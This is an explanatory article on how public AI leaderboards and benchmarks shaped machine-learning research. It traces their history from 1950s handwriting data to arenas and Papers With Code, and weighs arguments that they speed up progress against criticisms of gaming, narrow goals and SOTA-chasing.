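# How leaderboards shape AI research: competition, incentives and effects on the field

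## What leaderboards are and how research became a competition on them

In artificial intelligence research, a leaderboard is a public table that ranks models or methods by how well they do on a shared test. Researchers use leaderboards to compare methods, companies use them to advertise models, and buyers use them to choose a model. Leaderboards also turn research into a contest, because everyone can see the rankings and only one entry can rank first. People in the field have argued since at least the 1990s about whether that contest is good for the field.

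### The parts of a leaderboard

Most leaderboards rest on a benchmark, which is a fixed task with shared data and a scoring rule. In an invented example, a program has to name the species of bird in a photograph. The organisers publish several thousand labelled photographs for training and hold back 1,000 more as the test set, which is used only for scoring. A program's score is the share of those 1,000 it names correctly. After a year the leaderboard has four entries.

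| Rank | Entry | Correct out of 1,000 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alder | 912 | 91.2% |
| 2 | Birch | 909 | 90.9% |
| 3 | Cedar | 865 | 86.5% |
| 4 | Dogwood | 710 | 71.0% |

Alder's 91.2% is the state of the art, or SOTA, meaning the best published score on this benchmark. If the organisers added a closing date and a prize, they would have a contest, like the hundreds that companies and foundations have run on Kaggle, Google's data-science platform.

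Alder leads Birch by three photographs. Birch's team can try to build a better bird recogniser, which is slow, or it can make small changes to its program, submit each version and keep the one that scores highest. Suppose a new version is no better than the old one overall, but on 20 of the test photographs exactly one of the two is right, and each is equally likely to be the right one. The new version then has about a one in four chance of scoring at least four photographs higher than the old one, which is enough for first place. If the team submits five such versions, and we treat them as independent tries, the chance that at least one passes Alder is about three in four, even though none is better at recognising birds. This is called adaptive overfitting, which means fitting the chance features of a test set by repeatedly adjusting entries based on their scores on it.

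It is also a small case of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about monetary policy in the 1970s. The law is usually stated as the idea that a measure becomes less reliable once people have something to gain by raising it. Birch's 90.9% was a fair estimate of its skill until the team began trying to raise the number. Raising a score without improving the ability behind it is called benchmark gaming. Goodhart's law doesn't specify how much less reliable a measure becomes, so people have to measure the size of the effect on real leaderboards.

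### Static leaderboards and arenas

The bird table is a static leaderboard, which means every entry is scored on the same fixed test set. That works as long as there is an answer key. It works badly for a chatbot that has to write a letter of condolence, because there is no single correct answer.

Arena leaderboards avoid this problem by asking people to vote. A user types a request, two anonymous models answer it, and the user picks the better answer before learning which models wrote them. The best known is Chatbot Arena, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley opened in 2023.

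Votes only give wins and losses between pairs, so the operator needs a way to turn them into a ranking. The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each AI model gets one positive number, its strength s, and its chance of winning a vote is its share of the two strengths combined:

P(A beats B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

If A has strength 16 and B has strength 9, A should win 16 votes in 25, or 64%. In practice the operator works backwards, from the votes to the strengths, and looks for the set of strengths that would have made the recorded votes most probable. Arenas often print the result on a scale borrowed from chess, where a model's rating R is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of its strength, plus a constant. The same formula then reads:

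P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R(B) − R(A)) / 400))

On this scale a 64% chance of winning is a lead of 100 points, and a lead of 400 points is a 91% chance.

The formula lets an arena rank two models that have never been compared directly. If A beats B in 64% of votes and B beats C in 64%, the odds are 16 to 9 in each case, and multiplying them gives A a predicted 76% chance of beating C. This method assumes that a single number is enough to describe a model. If users prefer A for jokes and C for computer code, the order of the two depends on what share of users ask for jokes.

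### What a high place brings and what it costs

For academics, the main reward for topping a leaderboard is publication. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), a paper on what benchmark scores can justify, says that a new algorithm is justified largely by beating the state of the art on a relevant benchmark. Winning also improves a team's reputation. In machine translation, for example, teams compete every year on a shared task with freshly collected documents, and Graham explains in a chapter for the OECD that a win marks the team as a world leader in the area.

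Companies have more to gain from a high rank. *On the Workflows and Smells of Leaderboard Operations (LBOps)* (Zhao, Bangash and colleagues, 2024) calls leaderboards essential tools for software teams choosing a model from an outside supplier, so a high rank brings customers. It also helps with investors. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt observes in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems that technology chief executives now recite their company's score on MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, in presentations to shareholders. High scores also attract press coverage. *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024), a history of benchmarking, quotes the headline "GPT-4 beats 90% of humans in world's toughest exam" and points to Google's launch of its Gemini models, for which the company claimed state-of-the-art results on 30 of more than 50 benchmarks.

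The cost of competing varies enormously. Orr and Kang count 2,516 teams and over 38,900 entries by December 2023 in a Kaggle contest on detecting machine-written essays, or about 15 entries per team. Only a few teams could share the prize fund of a little over $110,000. For the top models on language-model leaderboards, the main expense is training, which can cost millions of dollars. Orr and Kang criticise rankings by score for leaving out this cost, along with the human labour and energy that went into the model. Running a leaderboard also takes work. The operators of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a prominent table for language models, have had to deal with thousands of user discussions, many about failed evaluations and outdated scores.

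### Highleyman's punch cards

Researchers first tested rival methods on the same data in handwriting recognition. In the late 1950s, several American laboratories had methods for reading hand-printed letters, but each had tested its method only on its own letters. *Pattern Recognition and Reading by Machine* (Bledsoe and Browning, 1959) described one of these methods. It projected a character onto a grid of 150 photocells, grouped the cells at random into pairs or larger sets, and stored the on-off patterns that each letter produced in each group. To read a new character, the computer counted how many of the character's patterns matched those stored for each letter and chose the letter with the highest count.

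Bledsoe and Browning's results for hand-printed characters ranged from 28% to 100%, depending on the size of the groups, the number of alphabets the computer had learned and whether it could use context. A competitor could hardly have known which figure to beat or whether the characters were easy to recognize.

At Bell Labs, Bill Highleyman and Louis Kamentsky built a scanner and asked 50 people to write out the 26 capital letters and the ten digits. This gave them 1,800 characters, each stored on punch cards as a 12-by-12 grid of black or white squares. They then ran other people's methods on the cards. Bledsoe and Browning's method, which had a reported accuracy of 78.4%, got 19.6% of the characters right.

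Bledsoe narrowed the gap somewhat when he tested the method on Highleyman's data himself. The fullest account is in a textbook, *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), by Hardt and Benjamin Recht. Bledsoe asked for the cards, and Highleyman mailed them to him. Bledsoe trained his method on 40 of the writers and tested it on the other ten, which may be the first time anyone split a dataset this way. After some tuning, he got the error down to about 60%. His accuracy was about twice what Bell Labs had found, but still only about half the published figure. Bledsoe blamed the small size of the dataset and guessed that good performance might take 1,000 alphabets.

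Chao Kong Chow, at the Burroughs Corporation, also used Bledsoe's split and reached an error rate of 41.7%. A group at the Stanford Research Institute later reached 31.7%, and found that human readers misread 15.7% of the same characters. These results could be ranked as a leaderboard, but the competition was slow because it relied on the US mail, and probably fewer than twenty copies of the data were ever sent out.

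When Highleyman offered copies of his data to anyone who would pay for duplication and postage, he called it an "unintended, incomplete, yet interesting, available and temporary standard" and wrote that a proper one would need more thought. Orr and Kang emphasize that the community adopted the data because it existed and was easy to get, and that Highleyman's reservations were forgotten.

### The common task framework

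The next step came from funders who had grown wary of paying for AI research. Through the 1960s the US Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, had funded AI generously and with few conditions, and much of the work fell far short of its promises. John Pierce, a Bell Labs executive, made the complaint most rudely: "To sell suckers, one uses deceit and offers glamour." Funding dried up in the 1970s, and many agencies were still reluctant to fund AI in the mid-1980s.

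Charles Wayne, a DARPA programme manager, restarted it in 1986 with a speech-recognition programme built around testing. His arrangement became known as the common task framework, in which researchers work on a shared task with shared data and a neutral party, in this case the US standards institute NIST, scores the results. Course slides from the University of Pennsylvania (2020) describe the process. The organisers first worked with the researchers to write a detailed task definition and evaluation plan, which they published. NIST wrote the scoring software and released it at the start, along with the training data and a development set for practice. It withheld the final test data for periodic public evaluations.

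Each part of the method addressed Pierce's criticisms. Teams could not choose their own metric or score their own work. They also had to explain their methods to the sponsor and the other teams when the results came out, which *Language resources, intelligence, and community* (Linguistic Data Consortium, 2018) singles out as the way to make sure that somebody learned something. An abstract for a 2011 meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) describes the original purpose as insurance against fraud. Funders also got a curve of falling error rates to show their superiors. According to *A survey of 25 years of evaluation* (Church and Hestness, 2019), no other sort of programme could have won funding at the time, at least in America.

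The researchers were less pleased, and one compared it to being back in first grade, with constant tests and someone telling you exactly what to do. Sceptics who shared Pierce's view objected that nobody can turn water into gasoline, whatever they measure. But Kenneth Church recalls that people who had objected to two tests a year were soon testing themselves every hour. Church and others describe this as hill climbing, in which researchers make a small change, check the score, and keep the change if the score went up. Some laboratories even joined the evaluations without any DARPA money.

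Much of this history comes from people close to the work. *From Human Language Technology to Human Language Science*, for example, credits the method with three decades of steadily improving technology. Its author, Mark Liberman, founded the Linguistic Data Consortium, which distributes this kind of shared data. That is a reason for some caution about how much of the improvement to credit to the method. The account of why funders wanted the method is easier to trust, since it hardly flatters the field.

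### From a personal web page to public arenas

Wayne's evaluations had a schedule and a list of participants, but the internet let researchers compare results without either. In 1987 David Aha, a doctoral student at the University of California, Irvine, put a collection of datasets online for anyone to download, and researchers were soon comparing their results on them. By 1995 there was a backlash, and at that year's main machine-learning conference Lorenza Saitta complained that the collection let people publish dull papers about tiny improvements to existing methods.

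Yann LeCun, one of the creators of the MNIST collection of handwritten digits, kept one of the first public leaderboards, a list of results on his personal website. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* reproduces the February 1999 version, which has 28 entries, from a simple linear classifier with 12.0% error to a neural network with 0.7%. Anyone with the data could compare a new method with these results in an afternoon.

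In the following decade, contests attracted money and large numbers of entrants. The Netflix Prize, which ran from 2006 to 2009 and offered $1 million for a better film-recommendation method, made the format popular with companies. Kaggle, which opened in 2010, turned it into a business. Its contests use two secret test sets, one for the running leaderboard and another, untouched until the end, that decides the winner. This design directly counters the trick that Birch's team played with the birds. The yearly ImageNet challenge, held from 2010 to 2017, did for academic computer vision what Kaggle did for companies. In its best-known task, programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. The textbook chapter *Datasets* points out that 118 of these were breeds of dog.

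By then there were too many tables for anyone to follow. Papers With Code, a website started in 2018, collected them and linked each score to its paper and code. One of its creators put its size at 1,500 leaderboards and more than 18,000 papers. It must have kept growing, because Zhao and colleagues downloaded 7,539 leaderboards from it for their 2024 study. They also searched the web for leaderboards that rank foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots, and found 1,045, of which 54% were on Papers With Code.

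Meta, which owned Papers with Code, shut the site down in July 2025. CodeSOTA's *Papers with Code shut down in July 2025* dates the closure to around 24 or 25 July. CodeSOTA offers a replacement and so has an interest in the story, but Coursera gives the same month. Meta seems to have made no announcement, and visitors were redirected to GitHub, the code-hosting site. The old data stayed public, but the live tables of best scores were gone. Because one company had stopped running it, the field was without its main scoreboard for most of a year. In May 2026 an employee of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, revived the name with a new site. A week after its launch, the site held about 3,000 results, according to Niels (2026), in *Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features*.

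Arenas changed who judges the models. Chatbot Arena needs no answer key or expert panel, and its format spread so fast that Zhao and colleagues had to discard several near-identical copies of its leaderboard from their sample. Companies could also try new tactics, such as entering private variants, which are unreleased versions of a model whose scores they can learn before they publish anything.

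### Three views of the contest

Church, Liberman and others who saw the DARPA programmes up close think that competition speeds up research, because a shared score settles arguments quickly, lets newcomers prove themselves and shows everyone which ideas to copy. Orr and Kang, and many critics before them, think that it misdirects research, because people work to raise the score and neglect whatever it doesn't measure. A third view is that the effect depends on a leaderboard's rules about who holds the test data, how often a team may submit and what it has to disclose.

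A person can hold more than one of these views. Hardt, who calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning," accepts nearly all of the critics' points, including those about gaming, narrow goals and the advantage to big companies. He still concludes that competition on benchmarks has been the main way machine learning advances.

The three camps disagree mostly about facts. They disagree about whether a leaderboard leads researchers to work harder, and whether the resulting methods also work on other data. They disagree about how much of a rising score is gaming, and whether a ranking is still meaningful after thousands of entries have been scored on the same test set. They also disagree about whether competition pushes a whole field into a single approach, and whether a group without a large budget can still win. Evidence can settle much of this, but it can't settle how much progress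 on hard-to-score problems a field should give up for faster progress on easy-to-score ones.

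## The case that leaderboards make research progress faster

Supporters of leaderboards think a shared test makes AI research much faster by preventing a lot of wasted time. In a field without one, researchers can argue for years about whose method is better, and nobody can be sure that a reported improvement is real.

### What a shared test changes

Kenneth Church, who helped revive statistical methods in language research in the 1990s, recalls that reviewers in computational linguistics used to give high marks to papers from their own school of thought and low marks to papers from rival schools. In information retrieval, the field behind search engines, researchers had used shared tests since the 1960s, and reviewers gave good marks to papers with good test results, whichever school they came from. Church says such results replaced the "highest paid person's opinion", or HiPPO, an acronym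 he borrows from Amazon. Few language papers had an evaluation section in the early 1990s, but nearly all had one a decade later.

Scores can also settle arguments between whole approaches. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), an interview with Moritz Hardt, opens with DARPA's first speech-recognition benchmark in 1987, on which the most advanced AI did no better than supposedly "dumb" statistical methods. The magazine says the result helped bring on an AI winter, with 25 years of scarce funding. But according to Church, speech and language work had nearly continuous funding for three decades from the mid-1980s. Perhaps the money went to the approach that did well on the test, as supporters of benchmarks would want.

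When everyone uses the same test, small improvements can accumulate. If each new entry removes 3% of the remaining errors, 23 entries in a row cut the error rate in half. Without a shared test, most of those improvements would go unnoticed. But they only add up if they are real. For a bird recogniser with a 10% error rate, removing 3% of the errors means three fewer mistakes on 1,000 photographs, which is the same as Alder's lead over Birch and could easily be luck. On 100,000 photographs it means 300 fewer mistakes, which would be very hard to get by luck.

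Mark Liberman gives a partly psychological explanation for why researchers keep working to raise their scores. As the Stanford statistician Donoho (2023) retells it in *Data Science at the Singularity*, the early speech contests turned research into a game that gripped people from moment to moment.

Leaderboards also help researchers without a reputation get taken seriously, because sceptics can check their scores. In 2012, when most computer-vision researchers had little interest in neural networks, a University of Toronto team entered one, now known as AlexNet, in the ImageNet challenge. Given five guesses per photograph, AlexNet missed the right label 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up, and much of the field soon switched to neural networks. In his essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt mentions a more recent upset, in which "David beat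 Goliath on reasoning benchmarks" and unsettled stock markets. He presumably means DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose R1 model matched OpenAI's o1 on several benchmarks in January 2025.

Funders benefit too, because falling error rates show them what they are paying for. But Church describes a large gap, which he names after the speech researcher Jack Godfrey, between systems' performance on academic tests and on the tasks sponsors cared about. Church and Kordoni (2022), in *Emerging Trends*, also warn that chasing state-of-the-art numbers displaces more promising work and could lead to another AI winter by creating unrealistic expectations.

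### Shared data, shared code and a contest

Donoho makes the most ambitious version of the argument. He thinks the real cause of recent progress is what he calls frictionless reproducibility, not deep learning or mysterious powers inside AI companies, as others believe. It has three parts: researchers share their data, they share code that others can rerun exactly, and they compete on a challenge with a scoring rule and a public leaderboard. "Frictionless" means that anyone can access all of this immediately with a single line of code, without asking permission. Somebody who hears about a new result can rerun it within minutes, change something and post a better score, and the next person starts from there.

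In Donoho's view a field needs all three parts, and he goes through what happens when one is missing.

| Missing part | What goes wrong | Donoho's example |
|---|---|---|
| Shared data | Researchers have no common dataset | Clinical research on private patient records |
| Shared code | Competitors can't build on each other's work | The Netflix Prize |
| A challenge | Nobody has defined the task | Exploratory data analysis |

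Only the challenge involves a leaderboard, so the case for leaderboards depends on whether sharing code and data would have been enough on its own. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a US Senate committee in September 2023 that such sharing had been crucial to recent advances. Donoho agrees, but says he came to believe, "against my inclinations", that challenges were essential too. He argues that a challenge reduces a whole research contribution to one number, so thousands of people care about the same number and have a reason to rerun one another's work.

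This is plausible, but some of Donoho's own examples don't need a leaderboard. One is Seurat, a software package for analysing gene activity in single cells. A biologist he worked with first asked whether to trust it, then insisted a few meetings later that nobody would take them seriously without it. Donoho looked at the competing packages and concluded that Seurat had spread because it was the easiest to learn and made attractive plots, and he mentions no contest. Another example is the rapid design of mRNA vaccines in 2020, which he credits to shared data and code.

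The comparison with psychology has the same weakness. *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science* (2025), which urges cognitive scientists to learn from machine learning, cites a large replication analysis in which 38% of the code was unusable and only 31% of the workflows reproduced. Psychologists could fix both problems without ranking anyone.

Donoho doesn't think contests are enough on their own. Some contests are so close that random tweaks can win by luck, and if the winners keep their code private, nobody else can find out what they did.

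### Why the rankings were useful

In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt (2026) asks why putting test sets on the internet led to advances in machine learning when, according to statistics textbooks, it shouldn't have worked. Statisticians prescribed keeping test sets locked away to prevent adaptive overfitting. Yet more than 15,000 papers report results on CIFAR-10, a public collection of tiny pictures in ten categories such as frogs and trucks, and researchers often tried out designs on it before scaling them up to ImageNet.

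Hardt answers that rankings carried over to new data even though scores didn't. Suppose somebody takes 1,000 new bird photographs in worse light, and Alder's score falls from 91.2% to 84%, Cedar's from 86.5% to 78% and Dogwood's from 71% to 60%. All three published scores overstated how well the programs would do on the new photographs, but anyone who picked Alder over Cedar still picked the better program. Hardt reports that this pattern has mostly held for real benchmarks: models finish in much the same order on CIFAR-10 as on ImageNet, and their order on ImageNet holds up well on many other datasets.

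A correct ranking was enough because a new algorithm mainly has to beat the state of the art, a norm that *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, following Hardt, calls the "iron rule" of machine learning. A researcher following this rule only needs to know whether the new method is better than the old one, which a test can show even if every absolute score is wrong. But a hospital that wants to know how often a program will miss a tumour needs an accurate score, and Hardt's argument gives it no reason to trust the score.

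He writes that the field got away with this "mostly by sheer luck" and doesn't claim that anybody planned it. In *The emerging science of benchmarks*, a 2024 talk at the machine-learning conference ICLR, he called benchmarks the keystone of the machine-learning community and said that researchers know little about them.

### What has broken since, and how to repair it

In October 2026 Quanta Magazine summed up Hardt's view by calling benchmarks "fundamentally broken" but "not unfixable". His essay describes three problems that came with large language models.

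The first problem is that these models train on huge amounts of text from the internet, and nobody outside the company knows how much of it resembles the test. A worse model may score higher because it trained on more text like the test. Hardt proposes fine-tuning each model (training it a little further) on the same task data before the test, so that all of them have the same preparation. This should work where testers can fine-tune the models, but companies don't always allow that.

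Another problem arises when operators combine many tests into one ranking, which they do because a language model can attempt almost any task. Hardt compares this to an election, where no method of combining votes is perfect. Suppose a leaderboard ranks models by their average place on three tasks. Model A comes first on two tasks and second on the third, while B comes second on two and first on the third. A leads, with an average place of 1.33 to B's 1.67. Then two weak models join. They finish behind both A and B on the first two tasks, but on the third they finish behind B and ahead of A, which drops to fourth. A's average becomes 2 while B's stays at 1.67, so B takes the lead although neither model has changed. Hardt says that benchmarks with more diverse tasks are necessarily more sensitive to irrelevant changes like this. An operator can choose how to balance diversity against stability,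 but can't remove the trade-off.

The hardest problem may be that models are becoming better than the people who grade them. One proposal is to use other models as judges, but they tend to favour themselves. Statisticians can correct some of this bias with a few human labels, but when the model under test is at least as good as the judge, even the best correction helps no more than doubling the number of human labels would. Another proposal is a dynamic benchmark, to which people keep adding examples that current models get wrong. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, a summary of work by Hardt's group from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reports that the group proved progress on such benchmarks can stall after a few rounds.

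Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, argue against reusing tests at all. A traditional benchmark draws its training and test examples from the same pool, so a bird recogniser is tested on new photographs of the kinds of bird it was trained on. People expect a chatbot to also handle tasks unlike anything in its training data, and a test of that ability is worthless if the data included the test questions. Every major language model the team had tried could give details of the contents of standard Kaggle test sets. They therefore propose treating a test as leaked as soon as anyone shares it online or sends it to a model over a network.

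Few public benchmarks would remain usable under that rule. Sculley and colleagues would replace them with a steady stream of new competitions, each on a fresh task. They argue that competition organisers have learned more than anyone about preventing leaks, because competitors will exploit whatever they can find. In a contest to detect alien radio signals, the organisers hid artificial signals in real telescope recordings and matched the averages and the spread. But they had generated the signals at a lower numerical precision than the background, and that tiny difference revealed the answers. In an earthquake-prediction contest, a few teams found and used a research paper that described the hidden test data.

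These stories are better evidence that leaks are hard to stop than that competitions are a "gold standard", because the leaks happened even though competent organisers ran the contests. Kaggle also has an interest in the conclusion, since its business is running competitions. Ten of the paper's eleven authors list Kaggle as their employer, and Sculley did the work there.

The proposal also conflicts with Donoho's, because he wants any stranger to be able to rerun any result. Sculley and colleagues say that if they have to choose between reproducibility and a test they can trust, they will choose the test. Having both is hard with language models, because the test data that lets a stranger check a result this year may be in a model's training data next year.

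### Whether ImageNet caused the progress

ImageNet is the best-known evidence that leaderboards speed up research. Quanta credits AlexNet's ImageNet win with starting the deep-learning revolution. Koch and Peterson's history, *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024), also argues that benchmarking created the conditions for deep learning, though it also led to a monoculture. But several other things changed in the same years, so leaderboards may not account for all of the progress.

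ImageNet was a large dataset as well as a contest, and neural networks need labelled examples with or without a ranking. AlexNet also ran on graphics chips, which had become powerful enough to train it in about a week. Donoho himself estimates that the world's computing budget had grown perhaps 10,000-fold since the smartphone era began, with another 1,000-fold from better ways of organising computation. Companies then spent billions of dollars on salaries and computing.

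The effect of investment is especially hard to separate from the effect of the leaderboard, because AlexNet's win was one reason companies invested. If a company hires a thousand researchers after seeing a leaderboard, the leaderboard deserves some credit for what they discover. But companies might have invested a few years later anyway, once somebody had built a profitable product with a neural network.

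Donoho thinks the contest mattered more than the winner. He says other designs could have produced the same jump in 2012, and that a different winner would have attracted the investment and improved in much the same way. But if that investment would have improved almost any method, it might have improved neural networks without a leaderboard.

Researchers built a dataset called ImageNot from noisy web data to be as unlike ImageNet as possible in everything but size. Hardt reports that the main model designs of the ImageNet era rank in the same order on both datasets. So the field probably didn't need ImageNet's particular photographs. It may not have needed a public contest either, since a laboratory comparing the designs in private would have found the same order.

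Donoho has better evidence from earlier decades. He points out that contests repeatedly raised performance from poor to human level on tasks such as face, fingerprint and speech recognition, using quite different technologies. Deep learning can't explain those gains, but computers were getting faster the whole time, which might explain some of them.

Donoho's account fits the newest models less well. In 2023 he called "brutal scaling", or making models and datasets ever larger, a lucky bet that was unlikely to keep working. Companies have kept scaling up since then, and Quanta now describes researchers creating new benchmarks, and models solving them, "with clockwork regularity". Donoho also complained that most of the big laboratories often share neither their data nor their models. If they have made this much progress without the sharing he considers necessary, scale accounts for more of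 that progress than he suggested.

To separate these causes, we would want to compare tasks that had similar data and computing power but got leaderboards years apart. If leaderboards speed up research, progress on each task should accelerate soon after its leaderboard opens. To measure this, researchers would have to rerun old programs on new data, because leaderboard scores may be inflated by gaming and tasks without a leaderboard would have no scores. Even then, the comparison could overstate the effect of leaderboards, because people may tend to start them for problems that already look solvable.

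Protein folding comes closer to such a comparison than ImageNet does, because its contest stayed much the same while other things changed. In CASP, held roughly every two years since 1994, teams predict a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence. Donoho describes decades of gradual improvement followed by a win for Google's DeepMind, which had entered with overwhelming computing power. The work behind that win led to a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, which *The Benchmarking Epistemology* counts as the first Nobel for benchmark-driven research. The contest had been running for more than twenty years by then, so it can't explain why the jump came when it did, but it gave DeepMind a well-defined problem and a neutral test that made the result hard to dispute.

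## The case that leaderboards point research at the wrong goals

CASP gave DeepMind a clear problem and a neutral test, but these help a field only if the problem is the right one. Critics of leaderboards think it often isn't. Some object that leaderboards reward the wrong qualities in a model. Others say that competing for rank leaves researchers too little time to learn why their methods work, or that constant ranking steers them away from ideas that take years to produce results. The Netflix Prize is a useful test of these complaints because it had clear rules, a large reward and a sponsor that later explained what it did with the results.

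### What a rank leaves out

In *Utility is in the Eye of the User*, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2020) frame the complaint about rank in economic terms. They compare the benefit, or utility, that a better model brings to a person who wants to use it with the benefit it brings to the leaderboard. They treat the leaderboard as an imaginary customer that values only rank, a description they admit is unorthodox.

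Users benefit from any gain in accuracy, but a gain improves a model's rank on a leaderboard only if it lifts the model past a rival. Users also care about running costs, speed, size and fairness, none of which affects the rank. Nobody knows exactly how much a given user benefits from each improvement, but the argument only requires that, other things being equal, a cheaper or fairer model is never worse for the user.

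In one of the paper's examples, a large model leads a language task with 92%, while two older, lighter methods score 78% and 81%. A small model scoring 85% would suit many users, but researchers have little reason to build it because it would score far below the leader. The paper cites the leaderboard for SNLI, a test of whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, where most entries were large models with over 85% accuracy.

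Suppose a new entry on the bird leaderboard, Elm, beats Alder by 0.2 percentage points but costs a buyer ten times as much to run.

| | Alder | Elm |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91.2% | 91.4% |
| Cost of 1,000 photographs | $1 | $10 |
| Cost of a million photographs | $1,000 | $10,000 |
| Expected mistakes in a million | 88,000 | 86,000 |

Elm ranks first, but a buyer with a million photographs would pay an extra $9,000 to avoid 2,000 mistakes, or $4.50 per mistake. That is a bad deal for a bird-watching app but possibly a good one for an airport trying to prevent bird strikes. Elm's lead is only two photographs out of the 1,000 in the test, so the buyer might pay more without getting fewer mistakes.

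Ranking systems by average accuracy can also hide unfairness. If everyone speaks the same amount, a speech recogniser that gets 95% of words right for nine-tenths of its users and 60% for the rest averages 91.5%. It would rank above one that gets 91% right for everyone.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky concede that people build cheap models anyway. DistilBERT, a compressed version of Google's language model BERT, is 40% smaller and 60% faster and keeps 97% of the original's performance. Users wanted lower costs, which gave its makers a good reason to build it without a leaderboard incentive. So leaderboards are only one incentive among several, and the paper, an opinion piece, doesn't estimate how much effort they divert.

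### Adding the costs to the table

One obvious reply is to publish the missing information. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky propose that leaderboards require every entrant to report things like model size, training time, energy use and delay. Users could then filter out models that are too big for them, choose how much weight to give each measure and re-rank the rest. In the bird example, if one more correct answer is worth v dollars, Elm is the better buy when

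0.002 × v > $0.009

because it gets 0.002 more answers right per photograph and costs $0.009 more. The order switches when v reaches $4.50. For a group of users with similar needs, an operator could estimate the weights by asking questions such as how much they would pay to halve a model's delay. It could also infer them from the models people already use, though companies rarely publish those figures.

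Some leaderboards and contests already considered more than accuracy in 2020. SNLI's leaderboard listed model sizes, and EfficientQA, a question-answering contest, limited the size of entries. In 2022, Stanford's HELM reported accuracy alongside six other measures, including fairness and efficiency. The ARC Prize, a contest on visual puzzles, now plots scores against the cost per task.

Adding measures may weaken the contest, though. Donoho thinks challenges work because thousands of people care about the same number. If every user has a separate ranking, nobody is clearly first. An operator can restore a single winner by fixing the weights, but competitors will then optimise for those weights, and many users will disagree with them. A spending cap seems like a better compromise, because everyone still competes on accuracy but nobody can raise it by building a model that is too expensive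 to use.

### Racing and understanding

Even if a leaderboard measured exactly what users wanted, researchers could finish a contest without knowing why the winner won. Hooker (1995) made this objection in *Testing Heuristics*, long before modern AI leaderboards, about algorithms for problems such as scheduling and logic. Hooker compared most experiments in the field to track meets. A researcher raced a new algorithm against known ones on standard problems, published if it won and dismissed it if it lost.

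According to Hooker, these races were hard to run fairly. Established programs had been refined for decades, and nobody could say how much tuning a new one should be allowed. The standard problems were also biased. They usually came from papers introducing a new algorithm, and journals published those papers because the algorithm had done well on the problems. Later algorithms had to do well on the same problems, so a method with different strengths looked like a failure.

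But Hooker's main complaint was that even a fair competition between programs teaches researchers very little. Each entrant combines every clever technique available, so when one program wins, no one can tell which technique was responsible.

Hooker wanted controlled experiments instead, and gave an example from work on satisfiability, the problem of finding true-or-false values for a set of variables that make every formula in a list true. A common method picks a variable, tries "true", simplifies the formulas and continues, then backs up and tries "false" if it hits a contradiction. Some rules for picking the variable work much better than others. Hooker and a colleague tested whether good rules work because they lead to subproblems that are more likely to have a solution, or because they make the subproblems simpler. They used a mathematical model of each explanation to predict which rules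 would do best, then ran programs that were identical except for the rule. The results refuted the first explanation and were consistent with the second.

Judged on speed alone, the study contributed nothing, since others had published faster programs. The researchers had deliberately left out the usual speed-ups to isolate the effect of the rule. Little had changed by 2022, when Nakkiran and Belkin complained in *Incentivizing Empirical Science in Machine Learning* that the leading conferences gave little support to experiments that neither prove a theorem nor improve an application.

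Hooker accepted benchmarks for development, where the aim is a fast finished product, but thought it was a mistake to use them for research as well. That distinction is harder to apply to machine learning, where the discovery is often a better product. Many machine-learning papers now include ablation studies, in which researchers remove one component at a time and measure how much the score falls. These studies are close to what Hooker asked for, and leaderboards neither prevent nor reward them.

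In 2018 Sculley, who later argued for Kaggle-style competitions, asked with other Google researchers whether machine learning was suffering from a "winner's curse". The phrase comes from auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. They argued that standards of evidence had not kept up with the pace of new results, and that this had sometimes slowed progress. In several cases, later teams tuned the older methods properly and found that the supposed advance shrank or vanished.

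This can happen without any dishonesty. Suppose a new method and an old one are equally good, and scores vary randomly between tuning runs with a standard deviation of half a point. If a team tries 200 settings of the new method and five of the old one, then reports the best result for each, the new method will appear about 0.8 points better on average. That is four times Elm's lead over Alder.

Racing seems to lower quality in another science, structural biology, where laboratories compete to publish the shapes of proteins. Economists found that teams did poorer work on the more competitive projects, and presented evidence that competition was the cause. But those laboratories couldn't see how far their rivals had got. A leaderboard shows everyone's latest score, which might make people more or less afraid of being beaten.

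Church and Kordoni make a narrower criticism of SOTA-chasing, their term for papers that report a record score and contribute little else of lasting value. One of their examples is a standard test of next-word prediction in which a placeholder had replaced many of the words, so programs earned credit for predicting the placeholder. Another is a 2019 reading comprehension contest that used 18 datasets, six each for training, development and the final test. The organisers published a ranking, but they could have tried many splits and learned when skill on one kind of question carries over to another.

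For contrast, Church and Kordoni point to TREC, a long-running series of search engine evaluations that forbids participants from advertising their results. One TREC report grouped the entries into three families of methods and compared the families, which was useful to readers regardless of who won. Church and Kordoni blame SOTA-chasing mainly on weak leadership and bad reviewing. They don't object to measuring progress, and they admire Charles Wayne's evaluations at DARPA, which had long-term goals.

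### Ideas that take years to pay off

Campolo's *State-of-the-Art* (2025) examines how leaderboards affect researchers' sense of time. He hypothesizes that ranking reduces conflict in AI, which has a long history of bitter arguments between schools of thought, because an agreed score lets researchers make small improvements without resolving those arguments. He also thinks the quick, clear feedback from each test keeps them motivated.

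Kenneth Church welcomes the same effect, and both views could be right. Settling an argument by score helps when people disagree about which program recognises more words, but it may do harm when they disagree about what the program should do.

Campolo also hypothesizes that benchmarks tie research to the present. Eighteenth-century authors wrote about the "present state of the art" in subjects such as navigation, and machine learning researchers have dropped the word "present" but kept the meaning. When models get close to a perfect score, somebody releases a harder test designed to leave current models some room to improve, so the next goal is always close to what the field can already do.

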